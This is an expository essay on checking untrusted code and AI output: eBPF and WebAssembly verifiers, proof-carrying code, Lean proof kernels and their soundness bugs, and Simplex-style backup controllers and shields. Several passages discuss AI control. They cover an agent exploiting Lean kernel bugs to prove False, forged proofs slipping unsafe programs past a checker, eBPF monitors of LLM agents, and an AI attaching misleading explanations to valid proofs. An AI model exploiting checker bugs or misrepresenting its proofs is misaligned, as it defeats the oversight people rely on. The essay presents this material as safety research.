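### WebAssembly

In 2017 Google announced that it would phase out Native Client in most of Chrome in favour of WebAssembly, which more browsers supported. WebAssembly is an instruction format for a virtual machine, and it leaves out the features that make x86 code hard to check. A program's code is not part of the memory it can read and write. Jumps can go only to the start or end of a surrounding block. A program that chooses which function to call while it is running must pick one from a table, and the system checks that the function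 has the expected type.

Before a program runs, a validator reads each function once and tracks the types of the values on a stack. For example, an instruction that adds two integers needs two integers on top of the stack and leaves one there. If either value would be a floating-point number instead, the validator rejects the program, even if the instruction is in a branch that never runs. The validator therefore rejects some programs that would have run safely, but this rarely matters because compilers don't normally produce such code.

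Validation alone does not confine the program's memory accesses. The software that translates WebAssembly into machine code must add a limit check to each access or arrange memory so that the hardware catches violations. The translator is therefore part of the trusted base. Emamdoost and McCamant found Google's choice understandable, since Chrome already had to trust a similar translator for JavaScript, but they argued that software fault isolation's smaller trusted base was still attractive elsewhere.

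Neither Native Client nor WebAssembly validation guarantees that a program ends. The surrounding system has to stop one that runs for too long.

### The eBPF verifier

An endless loop in a program running in the Linux kernel could hang the whole machine, and Linux cannot rely on stopping such a program from outside. Before Linux loads an eBPF program, its verifier therefore has to establish that the program will end. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier also checks that the program accesses only permitted memory, uses data with the right types, releases any locks and other resources it acquires, and does not overflow the stack.

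The verifier simulates each path through the program and records a range of possible values for each register. If a register holds a number from 5 to 15 and the program tests whether it is greater than 10, the verifier continues with 11 to 15 on one path and 5 to 10 on the other. It also tracks which bits have known values and which registers hold pointers to memory. If the program adds two pointers together, the verifier treats the result as an ordinary number, which the program can't use as an address. The verifier limits how many instructions and branches it examines and rejects programs that exceed the limits.

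Because the verifier works out ranges, programmers don't have to put a mask in front of every memory access. But it treats each register separately, so it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it always fits. The verifier records a range of 0 to 800 for both the second record's starting point and its length. It adds the two ranges, calculates that the record could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

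Jia and colleagues found 72 changes in popular eBPF projects that programmers had made only because the verifier rejected safe code. In 27 of these, programmers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. One caching system that in principle needed two programs ended up with seven. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), Zheng, Ji and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections from public reports and kernel tests. The source code was correct in 44 of them, or 19 per cent. This isn't an estimate of the share among all the verifier's rejections, because people mostly report the ones that puzzle them.

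| Checker | What it establishes | Does the program end? | A harmless program it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSalt | Memory accesses and jumps stay in the sandbox, with no system calls | Not checked | An unmasked jump to an address that is always safe |
| WebAssembly validator | Types and jumps are correct; the translator has to confine memory accesses | Not checked | A type error in a branch that never runs |
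| eBPF verifier | Memory, types, resources and stack use are safe | Yes | Two records that always fit into a buffer |

### The price of accepting more programs

Kernel developers have steadily extended the verifier to accept more programs. By Linux 6.11 it had more than 22,000 lines of code, about eleven times as many as the first version. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, counted 2,766 defects in eBPF between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 520 were in the verifier, 222 in the compiler that turns approved programs into machine code, and 1,851 in the runtime, which includes the kernel functions that approved programs call. Not all of these were exploitable, but they show that the compiler and runtime also have to work correctly.

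One of the verifier's defects arose when developers added a new type of pointer. The verifier has to forbid arithmetic on a pointer that might be null until the program has tested it. It did this with a list of pointer types, and allowed arithmetic on any type not on the list. The developers left the new type off the list, so a program could make the verifier's record of a value differ from the real value, and use the difference to read and write kernel memory. RockSalt's tables list what is allowed, so a similar omission there would make it block a safe program instead of creating a security hole.

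Researchers have verified parts of the eBPF verifier. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026) report in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* that a tool called Agni has proved the verifier's arithmetic and branching operations sound in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) describes a new multiplication method for the part of the verifier that tracks individual bits. Linux adopted this method in version 6.18.

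These proofs missed a type of bug that affected Linux for more than three years. Suppose the verifier's record of a register's bits shows that it holds exactly 15, but the recorded range is 0 to 15. The program tests whether the number is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed a path that the program could never take. On that path the range was 0 to 10, while the bits still gave 15. The verifier could not represent "no possible value", so it eventually discarded its information about the register and continued. It could then reject a valid program because of code that would never run. In one case, valid networking programs failed to load after a reboot, and an entire cluster of servers lost its connections. The proofs relied on the assumption that at least one value was always possible, which is true only on paths that the program can take.

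Vishwanathan and colleagues added a check for such contradictions, which increased verification time by 1.48 per cent on average. Other projects let programmers supply a proof when the verifier's own analysis is too coarse, as with the 800-byte buffer. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the proof checker that one of these projects had added to the kernel, and showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted.

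### When an AI system writes the code

The same guarantees about memory hold when an AI system writes the program, provided the checker and the rest of the trusted base are sound. If the AI system might be trying to escape, Native Client is a better model than eBPF, because its designers assumed that a program could be malicious. Jia and colleagues say eBPF's safety model covers programming errors but not deliberate attacks, and assumes that someone with full privileges installs the programs.

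None of these checkers shows that a program does its job. In *HEIMDALL*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) found nine bugs in widely used eBPF programs that the verifier had accepted. One program returned the number 2 to let a network packet through, but at that point in the system 2 means "drop the packet". In Meta's load balancer, a programmer had written "=", which changes a value, instead of "==", which compares two values. A program for monitoring file activity copied about 4,000 bytes for each file name, however short the name, which exposed kernel memory to users. The verifier had checked only that the data fitted into its destination.

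If a trusted program already exists, a tool can compare the AI's version with it. Dasu and colleagues had a language model translate 115 eBPF programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. A separate tool used a solver to search for any input on which the two versions behaved differently, and proved 109 of the translations equivalent. This method requires trust in the comparison tool but not in the language model. It cannot show that the original program did what its author wanted.

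New programs have nothing to be compared with. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had AI agents write and configure schedulers, which decide which task gets the processor next. In one test, the Linux kernel compiled 1.79 times as fast with the scheduler the agents chose as with the default. The eBPF verifier checks that a new scheduler is memory-safe and that its code terminates, but a scheduler can pass both checks and still never run some task. The researchers' system therefore also analyses the code for unfairness, tests it in a small virtual machine, and goes back to the old scheduler if performance drops. These extra steps make a bad scheduler less likely to stay in use, but tests cannot rule one out.

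AI systems also have to learn to write code that the checker will accept. Zheng and colleagues gave three language models 75 eBPF programs that the verifier had rejected. The models had to produce repairs that the verifier accepted and that also passed tests of what the program does. Given only the verifier's log, they fixed between 0 and 37 per cent of the programs at the first attempt. A tool that located where the verifier had lost information it needed raised the success rate by 11 to 21 percentage points. The study didn't include the strongest models.

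Some developers use eBPF to supervise agents rather than to run code that agents have written. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) presents Argus, which uses eBPF programs in the kernel to relate an agent's requests to the files it opens and the connections it makes. Because these programs run in the kernel, a compromised agent has difficulty tampering with them. *Agent-Warden* (2026) uses eBPF to track which processes and files an agent's work involves. The verifier checks the monitor's code, which reduces the risk that the monitor will crash the machine but does not show that it detects the right actions. *Agent-Warden* also assumes that the kernel, the verifier and the eBPF runtime are trustworthy.

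## Checking a proof that the untrusted system supplies

The eBPF verifier cannot prove that the second record always fits into the 800-byte buffer, but the argument is one line: u + (800 − u) = 800, where u is the length of the first record. If the author sends this argument with the code, a checker only has to confirm that each step follows, so it can accept programs it could not have analysed alone.

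### Why checking is easier than finding

To factorise 8,051 by trial division, a person tries 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and succeeds at the 23rd prime, 83. Someone who receives the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. With longer numbers, the search grows enormously while the multiplication stays quick.

The same gap appears in logic. Consider the formula

(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z)

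If x and z are true and y is false, each bracket contains something true, so the assignment satisfies the formula. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the formula, even if the formula has 100 variables and therefore about 10<sup>30</sup> possible assignments.

But if no assignment satisfies a formula, no single example can prove it, and the known kinds of proof can be extremely long. Safety claims usually have the same problem, because they are claims that no run of a program ever breaks the rule.

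A weak verifier can check more if it can ask random questions. Suppose a powerful but untrusted prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always answer correctly if the networks differ, but otherwise it can only guess, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a polynomial-time verifier can use such questions to check any claim that a computer could decide with polynomial space, including the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment. However, the prover may need an astronomical amount of computation, and the claim has to be mathematically precise.

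### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the asymmetry to programs in the 1990s. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes a method in which the host, such as an operating system, accepts machine code from strangers:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It states when each operation is allowed, what the program may assume at the start and what must hold at the end.
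2. A simple procedure goes through the code and writes out a formula, the verification condition. If the formula is provable under the policy's rules, the code complies.
3. The author finds a proof of the formula, by any means, and attaches it to the code.
4. The host computes the formula again from the code it received and checks the attached proof. If the proof is valid, the code runs with no further checks.

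Suppose the code is a packet filter, which decides which network packets an application receives. The policy promises that every packet is at least 64 bytes long and lets the filter read only bytes inside the packet. Positions start at 0, and p is a position that the filter has taken from the packet itself:

| Code | What the author must prove | Provable? |
|---|---|---|
| Read byte 12 | 12 < length | Yes, because length ≥ 64 |
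| Read byte p | p < length | No, because p could be anything |
| If p < length, read byte p | If p < length, then p < length | Yes |

The procedure that writes the formula needs only one rule for each kind of instruction. A read adds the condition that the address is readable, and a branch makes the later conditions depend on the outcome of the test. If the program contains a loop, its author must also supply an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. In Necula's example, a program adds up the numbers in a list, and the invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. Finding a good invariant can be difficult, but checking one only requires proofs that it holds when the loop first starts and that one pass through the loop preserves it.

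The host does not need to know who wrote the code or the proof. If somebody alters either in transit, validation will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. But the host must trust the proof checker, the procedure that writes the formula, and the policy, including its description of the processor.

Necula and Lee had tested the method in 1996 on packet filters hand-written in assembly language for DEC Alpha processors. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and less than 4 kilobytes of stack memory. The filters then ran without run-time checks, so they were faster than the alternatives. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley Packet Filter, the interpreter from which eBPF later developed. It took 10,500 packets compared with a filter in the safe language Modula-3, and 28,000 compared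 with software fault isolation. The researchers' network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took about 28 seconds.

Producing the proofs was the hard part, as it was for the slow ARM system that built one for each program. In mathematics, at least, AI has since made this much faster. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its AI had generated in 11 days.

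### What a proof kernel trusts

Programs such as Lean and Coq include elaborate tools that help people and AI systems construct proofs. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks the finished proof against the rules of the underlying logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust the other tools, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof they produce.

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. If an author applies that function to a proof of C instead, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the result, much as the WebAssembly validator rejects an integer addition on floating-point numbers. A long proof consists of many such steps, and the kernel can check them without any information about the proof's overall strategy.

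Anyone who relies on the result must trust the kernel's code, its compiler and hardware, and the axioms. Most mathematics in Lean uses three axioms: statements that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from anything that is not empty, and equivalent objects become equal when grouped together. The logic as a whole must also be free of contradictions. Kang and Kim point out that this consistency is enough to trust a proof that a program never breaks a rule. If the claim were false, some finite run would break the rule. That run could be confirmed step by step within the logic, which would then prove both the claim and its opposite.

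Proof writers can accidentally enlarge the trusted base. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a Lean command, native_decide, that accepts the output of a compiled program as part of a proof. This adds the entire compiler to the trusted base, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. Careful users therefore have Lean list every axiom a proof depends on, which reveals whether the proof uses native_decide.

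### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

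The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. The formal statement was right, because it came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it. The files compiled for dozens of people. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several kernels accepted an exported copy of the proof that contained only data, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected their checks.

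Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that that copy is about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda, a kernel written independently in Rust, checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another kernel, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Five files exceeded the default step limit of a third kernel, lean4lean, but passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The release of con-leche that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it did not support one type in it, so he used a newer version.

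None of these kernels could have found the proof, and people could rely on it without first understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a reading guide that Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages, but it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, including nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche, and all of them accepted it after five hours. The rewrite did not make the theorem more certain in principle, but people have a much better chance of reading 76,000 lines than 17 million.

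### When the kernel is wrong

Lean has accepted a false proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1, you always reach 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the supposed disproof to a short proof of False. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls a kernel bug that permits this a soundness bug. A single soundness bug can make every statement provable, because any statement follows from False.

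de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. When Lean's kernel translated one kind of nested definition, an argument could disappear before the kernel had checked its type. Nanoda did check that argument, but the copy Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which let the false proof through at another point. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

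Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, drew harsher lessons. Lean builds recursive definitions into its kernel, whereas systems such as HOL Light derive them outside the kernel from a few simple axioms, so a mistake in the derivation cannot cause a contradiction. He also knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

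Two days later de Moura reported such cases. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used a specialised AI to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one he found. This is good evidence that a second kernel helps, although these bugs were found by deliberate search. Paulson's point about size still seems right. A second kernel also helps less if its authors copied the first. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents lean4lean, the first complete checker for Lean 4 besides the official one, but lean4lean followed the official code in handling these definitions, so it had the same bug.

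AI systems have kept finding such mistakes. According to Kang and Kim, Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness bugs that OpenAI had reported. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove False in two different ways. A system that is supposed to prove its own safety might look for bugs like these instead of a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked, but he thought that kernels themselves needed to be proved correct.

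Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche and proving it correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) states that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of False if that set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, which makes the argument slightly circular, but a bug in that kernel would matter only if this proof relied on it. Bugs in the compiler could still cause errors, so he had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Two different compilers are unlikely to make the same mistake.

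Even if the kernel is perfect, other software must report its result accurately. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text, which made Lean 4.33.1 display a nonsensical short proof as checked. Alpöge's proof was compiled with the same version, so the other kernels' checks of the exported copy are an important part of the evidence for it.

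### Running only AI that comes with a proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending proof-carrying code to every powerful AI system. People would specify what a system must never do, AI would search for a proof that the system complies, and the hardware would run nothing without a valid proof. Since neural networks are hard to reason about, they suggested using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that people can verify. They considered provable safety the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling.

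David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components: a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

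The verifier has made the most visible progress since 2023, when critics could reasonably doubt that anyone would ever produce proofs of the necessary length. By late 2026 AI systems had written proofs of many millions of lines and helped to verify the kernels that check them. De Moura now worries about scale, because one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and the current way of running external kernels will not scale to libraries of a billion lines. But easier proof-writing helps much less with the specification and the world model, which most of the objections concern.

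### Does the theorem say what people meant?

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible but false formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, but a mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous.

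In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated a theorem resembling Goldbach's conjecture. The theorem required the result of a subtraction to be 0 when it should have required two numbers to be equal. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 3 + 3 counted as a way of writing 20. Six kernels accepted the proof, which used 3 + 3 for each of 999,998 even numbers, although that sum is correct only for 6.

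A safety specification could fail in the same way if its rule permits too much, even though the proof is valid. The usual reply is that a statement is far shorter than its proof, so people can concentrate on reading the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to check one line and some well-studied definitions, however long the proof was. They can also test a statement on examples, as Karazoupis did when he tried the number 20.

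This reply works best when the definitions already exist. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines on top of the Mathlib library. Nobody has a library of vetted definitions for a rule about harm to people. The reply is better evidence for proofs about narrow rules, such as the spending cap or access to memory, than for proofs that an AI is safe in general.

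People can also be misled about which claim a proof covers. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical papers in October 2026, and Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not match the proof written in English. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but the check does not verify the argument people read. An AI system could likewise attach a valid proof to its code and a misleading explanation of what the proof establishes.

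### Does the model match the world?

Kang and Kim stress that a safety proof is about a model of how a program runs. It applies to the deployed system only if that system can do nothing the model leaves out, and no kernel can check this. RockSalt's designers had a manual to work from and could test their processor model against a real chip. No manual describes how a patient will respond to a new drug or what a crowd will do after reading a message. Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs can at best cover rough approximations of physical behaviour.

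Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can be inexact if it allows for a wide range of possible behaviour. A proof then holds for every case in the range, and sensors can check whether reality stays inside it. Engineers do this with bridges and aircraft. But a checker that uses a very cautious model will block many plans that would have turned out well. The gap between model and reality is much smaller for behaviour that stays inside a computer, where proofs of memory safety or correct access control are already useful.

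### How much of a neural network can people verify?

Neural networks pose another problem, because a network's weights contain no explanation that a proof could follow. Researchers therefore mostly verify simple properties of small networks. One common property is local robustness. For an image x and a small number ε, the verifier must show that

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

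In words, no change of up to ε per pixel alters the network's answer. This avoids defining what a cat looks like, but it covers only images very close to x, and the network's answer for x itself may be wrong.

Many verifiers track a range of values for each unit in the network, as the eBPF verifier does for each register, and they lose information in the same way. Suppose two units receive the same number between 0 and 1 and pass it on unchanged, and the network then subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. The verifier can narrow the range by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU, the most common unit in these studies, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit gives two cases. If the inputs to n units could each be positive or negative, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to consider.

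*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that this approach could work for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units, and one property limited the score the network could give a particular advisory when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Later tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can verify local robustness for some image classifiers with millions of parameters.

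Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter scaled up further in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) by giving up exact analysis. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most frequent answer. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, 49 per cent of the answers were both correct and certified against any change smaller than 0.5 in Euclidean distance. The certificates have a small statistical chance of error and apply to the classifier with noise added.

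Proofs about what a language model has learned are much harder. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Checking every input gives an exact result but quickly requires too much computation. They found that shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the model worked, and that gaps in that understanding weakened the bounds. Leading language models are vastly larger, and people want to know more about them than their accuracy on one simple task.

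Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion of rewriting a network as ordinary code would avoid this problem, but only if AI can extract most of what the network has learned. A more modest option is to leave the network unverified and require proofs for the programs it writes. Mathematicians could accept Claude's proof without Alpöge having to prove anything about Claude, and a host that uses proof-carrying code does not have to prove anything about the code's author. But this covers only outputs for which somebody can state a formal requirement, and an AI system that gives advice or negotiates by email produces very few such outputs.

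## Switching to a simple backup controller in physical systems

A neural network that steers a car or an aircraft gives a new command many times a second, and engineers cannot attach a proof to each one. Blocking bad commands isn't enough either, because a car keeps moving after a gate blocks its next command, whereas money stays where it is when the payments gate blocks a transfer. A backup controller has to take over early enough to prevent an accident.

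*Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller that may be too complex for anyone to verify normally runs the machine. A backup controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe. A monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state where the backup could no longer guarantee safety. An alternative approach is to build several different versions of the same software in the hope that they won't all fail together. According to Foo's summary, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha held that reliability depends less on such diversity than on one simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions.

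### The recoverable region

The recoverable region, R, is the set of states from which the backup will keep the system safe if it takes over immediately. For a car, a state might consist of its speed and its distance from an obstacle. Suppose the monitor checks the state every T seconds. When the system is in state x, the monitor lets the advanced controller continue only if

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, T) contains every state the system could get to before the next check. This is the switching condition. The monitor does not have to predict what the advanced controller will do, only how far the machine could get in T seconds. The advanced controller can therefore have any design, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013) note, as long as the system stays inside the region.

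Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. After the monitor decides to brake, the car continues at the same speed for half a second and then slows by 5 metres per second squared. With speed v, delay t and braking a, it needs

v × t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

to stop. At this speed, the car is in the recoverable region only if the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. The monitor has to act slightly earlier, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every tenth of a second and the car can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second squared, the car could be 2 metres closer by the next check and travelling at 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 51.4 metres to stop, so the monitor should switch once the obstacle is less than about 53.4 metres away.

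Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, show one way to establish such a region. A barrier certificate is a function of the state whose value shows that the system cannot become unsafe while the backup is in control. For the car, once the brakes are working, a suitable function is d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle. Both d and the braking distance v²/(2a) shrink by v metres per second, so the difference between them stays the same. If it was zero or more when braking began, the car stops in time, and proving this requires no analysis of the neural network.

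### When the monitor is wrong about the road

If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres to stop. A monitor still set for a dry road brakes at 50 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 51 kilometres per hour.

| Road | Braking the monitor assumes | Distance at which it brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
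| Dry | 5 m/s² | 50 m | Stops just in time |
| Wet | 5 m/s² | 50 m | Hits the obstacle at 14 m/s |
| Wet | 2.5 m/s² | 90 m | Stops just in time |
| Dry | 2.5 m/s² | 90 m | Stops 40 m too early |

The proof about the backup is still valid, but it assumes a different road from the one the car is on. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha make the same point in *RSimplex* about physical failures, which can change how a machine responds so that the original design no longer works. Engineers can make the monitor always assume the worst road, but it then takes over on dry roads when it doesn't need to, which is this method's version of a false block. They can also limit the car to about 14.6 metres per second, from which it can stop within 50 metres even in the wet. Or they can add a sensor that measures grip, but the guarantee then depends on that sensor too.

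A cautious calculation of the recoverable region also causes unnecessary switches. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) combined calculations made in advance with others made while the system runs. For an inverted pendulum, a standard test in which a controller balances a pole, the usable region was 227 per cent larger than with an earlier method. By 2025 researchers had software that could enlarge the region during operation or, if that failed, try to repair the backup controller. They applied it to autonomous driving on a race track.

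### Shields for systems that learn

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent may try dangerous actions to find out what happens. A shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

To build a shield, people supply a safety property as a finite-state machine, along with a rough finite model of the surroundings. A program combines the two into a game in which the surroundings and the agent take turns. The program starts with all the states that satisfy the safety property, then removes any state in which the surroundings could make a move that leaves the agent no way to stay within the remaining states. It repeats this until it finds no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, which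 corresponds to the recoverable region, and the shield allows only actions that keep the game inside it.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in when the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The level could rise by 6 litres in that time, so the shield forbids the agent to open the valve above 93 litres. A gate that checked only for an immediate overflow might let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. Between these limits, the agent can experiment to save energy.

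Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the surroundings behave as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, according to the model, taking it could leave the agent unable to avoid breaking the rule.

The tests were small. They included a water-tank game with 602 states, grids of 9 by 9 and 15 by 9 squares, and a simulated car on a field of 480 by 480 pixels. Computing each of these shields took about two seconds or less. With a shield, the car learned faster and never crashed, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the video game Seaquest, the shield forced a submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score. But the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the learning agent had only the picture on the screen. A shield in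 the real world would have to get this information from sensors.

Later work has tried to reduce the difficulties that the model creates. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves unknown quantities as parameters in the safety proof so that the shield can adapt. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) considers models in which the outcome of an action depends partly on chance. If every action carries some small risk, a strict shield would have to forbid them all, so a limit on the probability of harm is more useful.

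### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

The best evidence from real use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with the US Air Force and NASA to guard against human pilots' mistakes. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

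The system continually predicts what would happen if it took over. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) describes how it scans a digital map of the terrain around the predicted flight path and reduces it to a profile of the highest point at each distance. It then calculates a recovery path: a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity and a climb. When waiting any longer would make that path too low, the autopilot carries out the manoeuvre. This works like the switching condition for the car, with the pilot as the advanced controller. The calculation is the same whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted.

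Over 22 years of development, an experimental F-16 made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries, and over 40 pilots evaluated the system. Later tests covered dives of up to 90 degrees and inverted flight. The testers measured the safety margin as the number of seconds later the recovery could have started without a crash. They first simulated every run over smooth terrain, flew the initial runs with a margin of at least four seconds, and reduced the margin to no less than 1.5 seconds for selected runs.

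Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported that the head of the company's Israeli business repeated these figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. The count of saves comes from the manufacturer and does not measure how often the system failed or intervened needlessly. Still, a dozen saved aircraft is strong evidence that a backup with one manoeuvre can prevent deaths.

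The designers rank preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system switches itself off if it cannot verify the sensors that measure the aircraft's orientation, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground. A sound gate instead blocks whatever it cannot establish as safe. That works for payments, where refusing is harmless, but an unnecessary manoeuvre at low altitude can be fatal.

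The system also depends on facts that are easy to obtain. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, says it relies on GPS and a terrain database, and terrain rarely changes. A version that also prevents mid-air collisions has to know where other aircraft are. That version performed well in flight tests in 2017, but AFRL later reported that it could not enter service without a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft.

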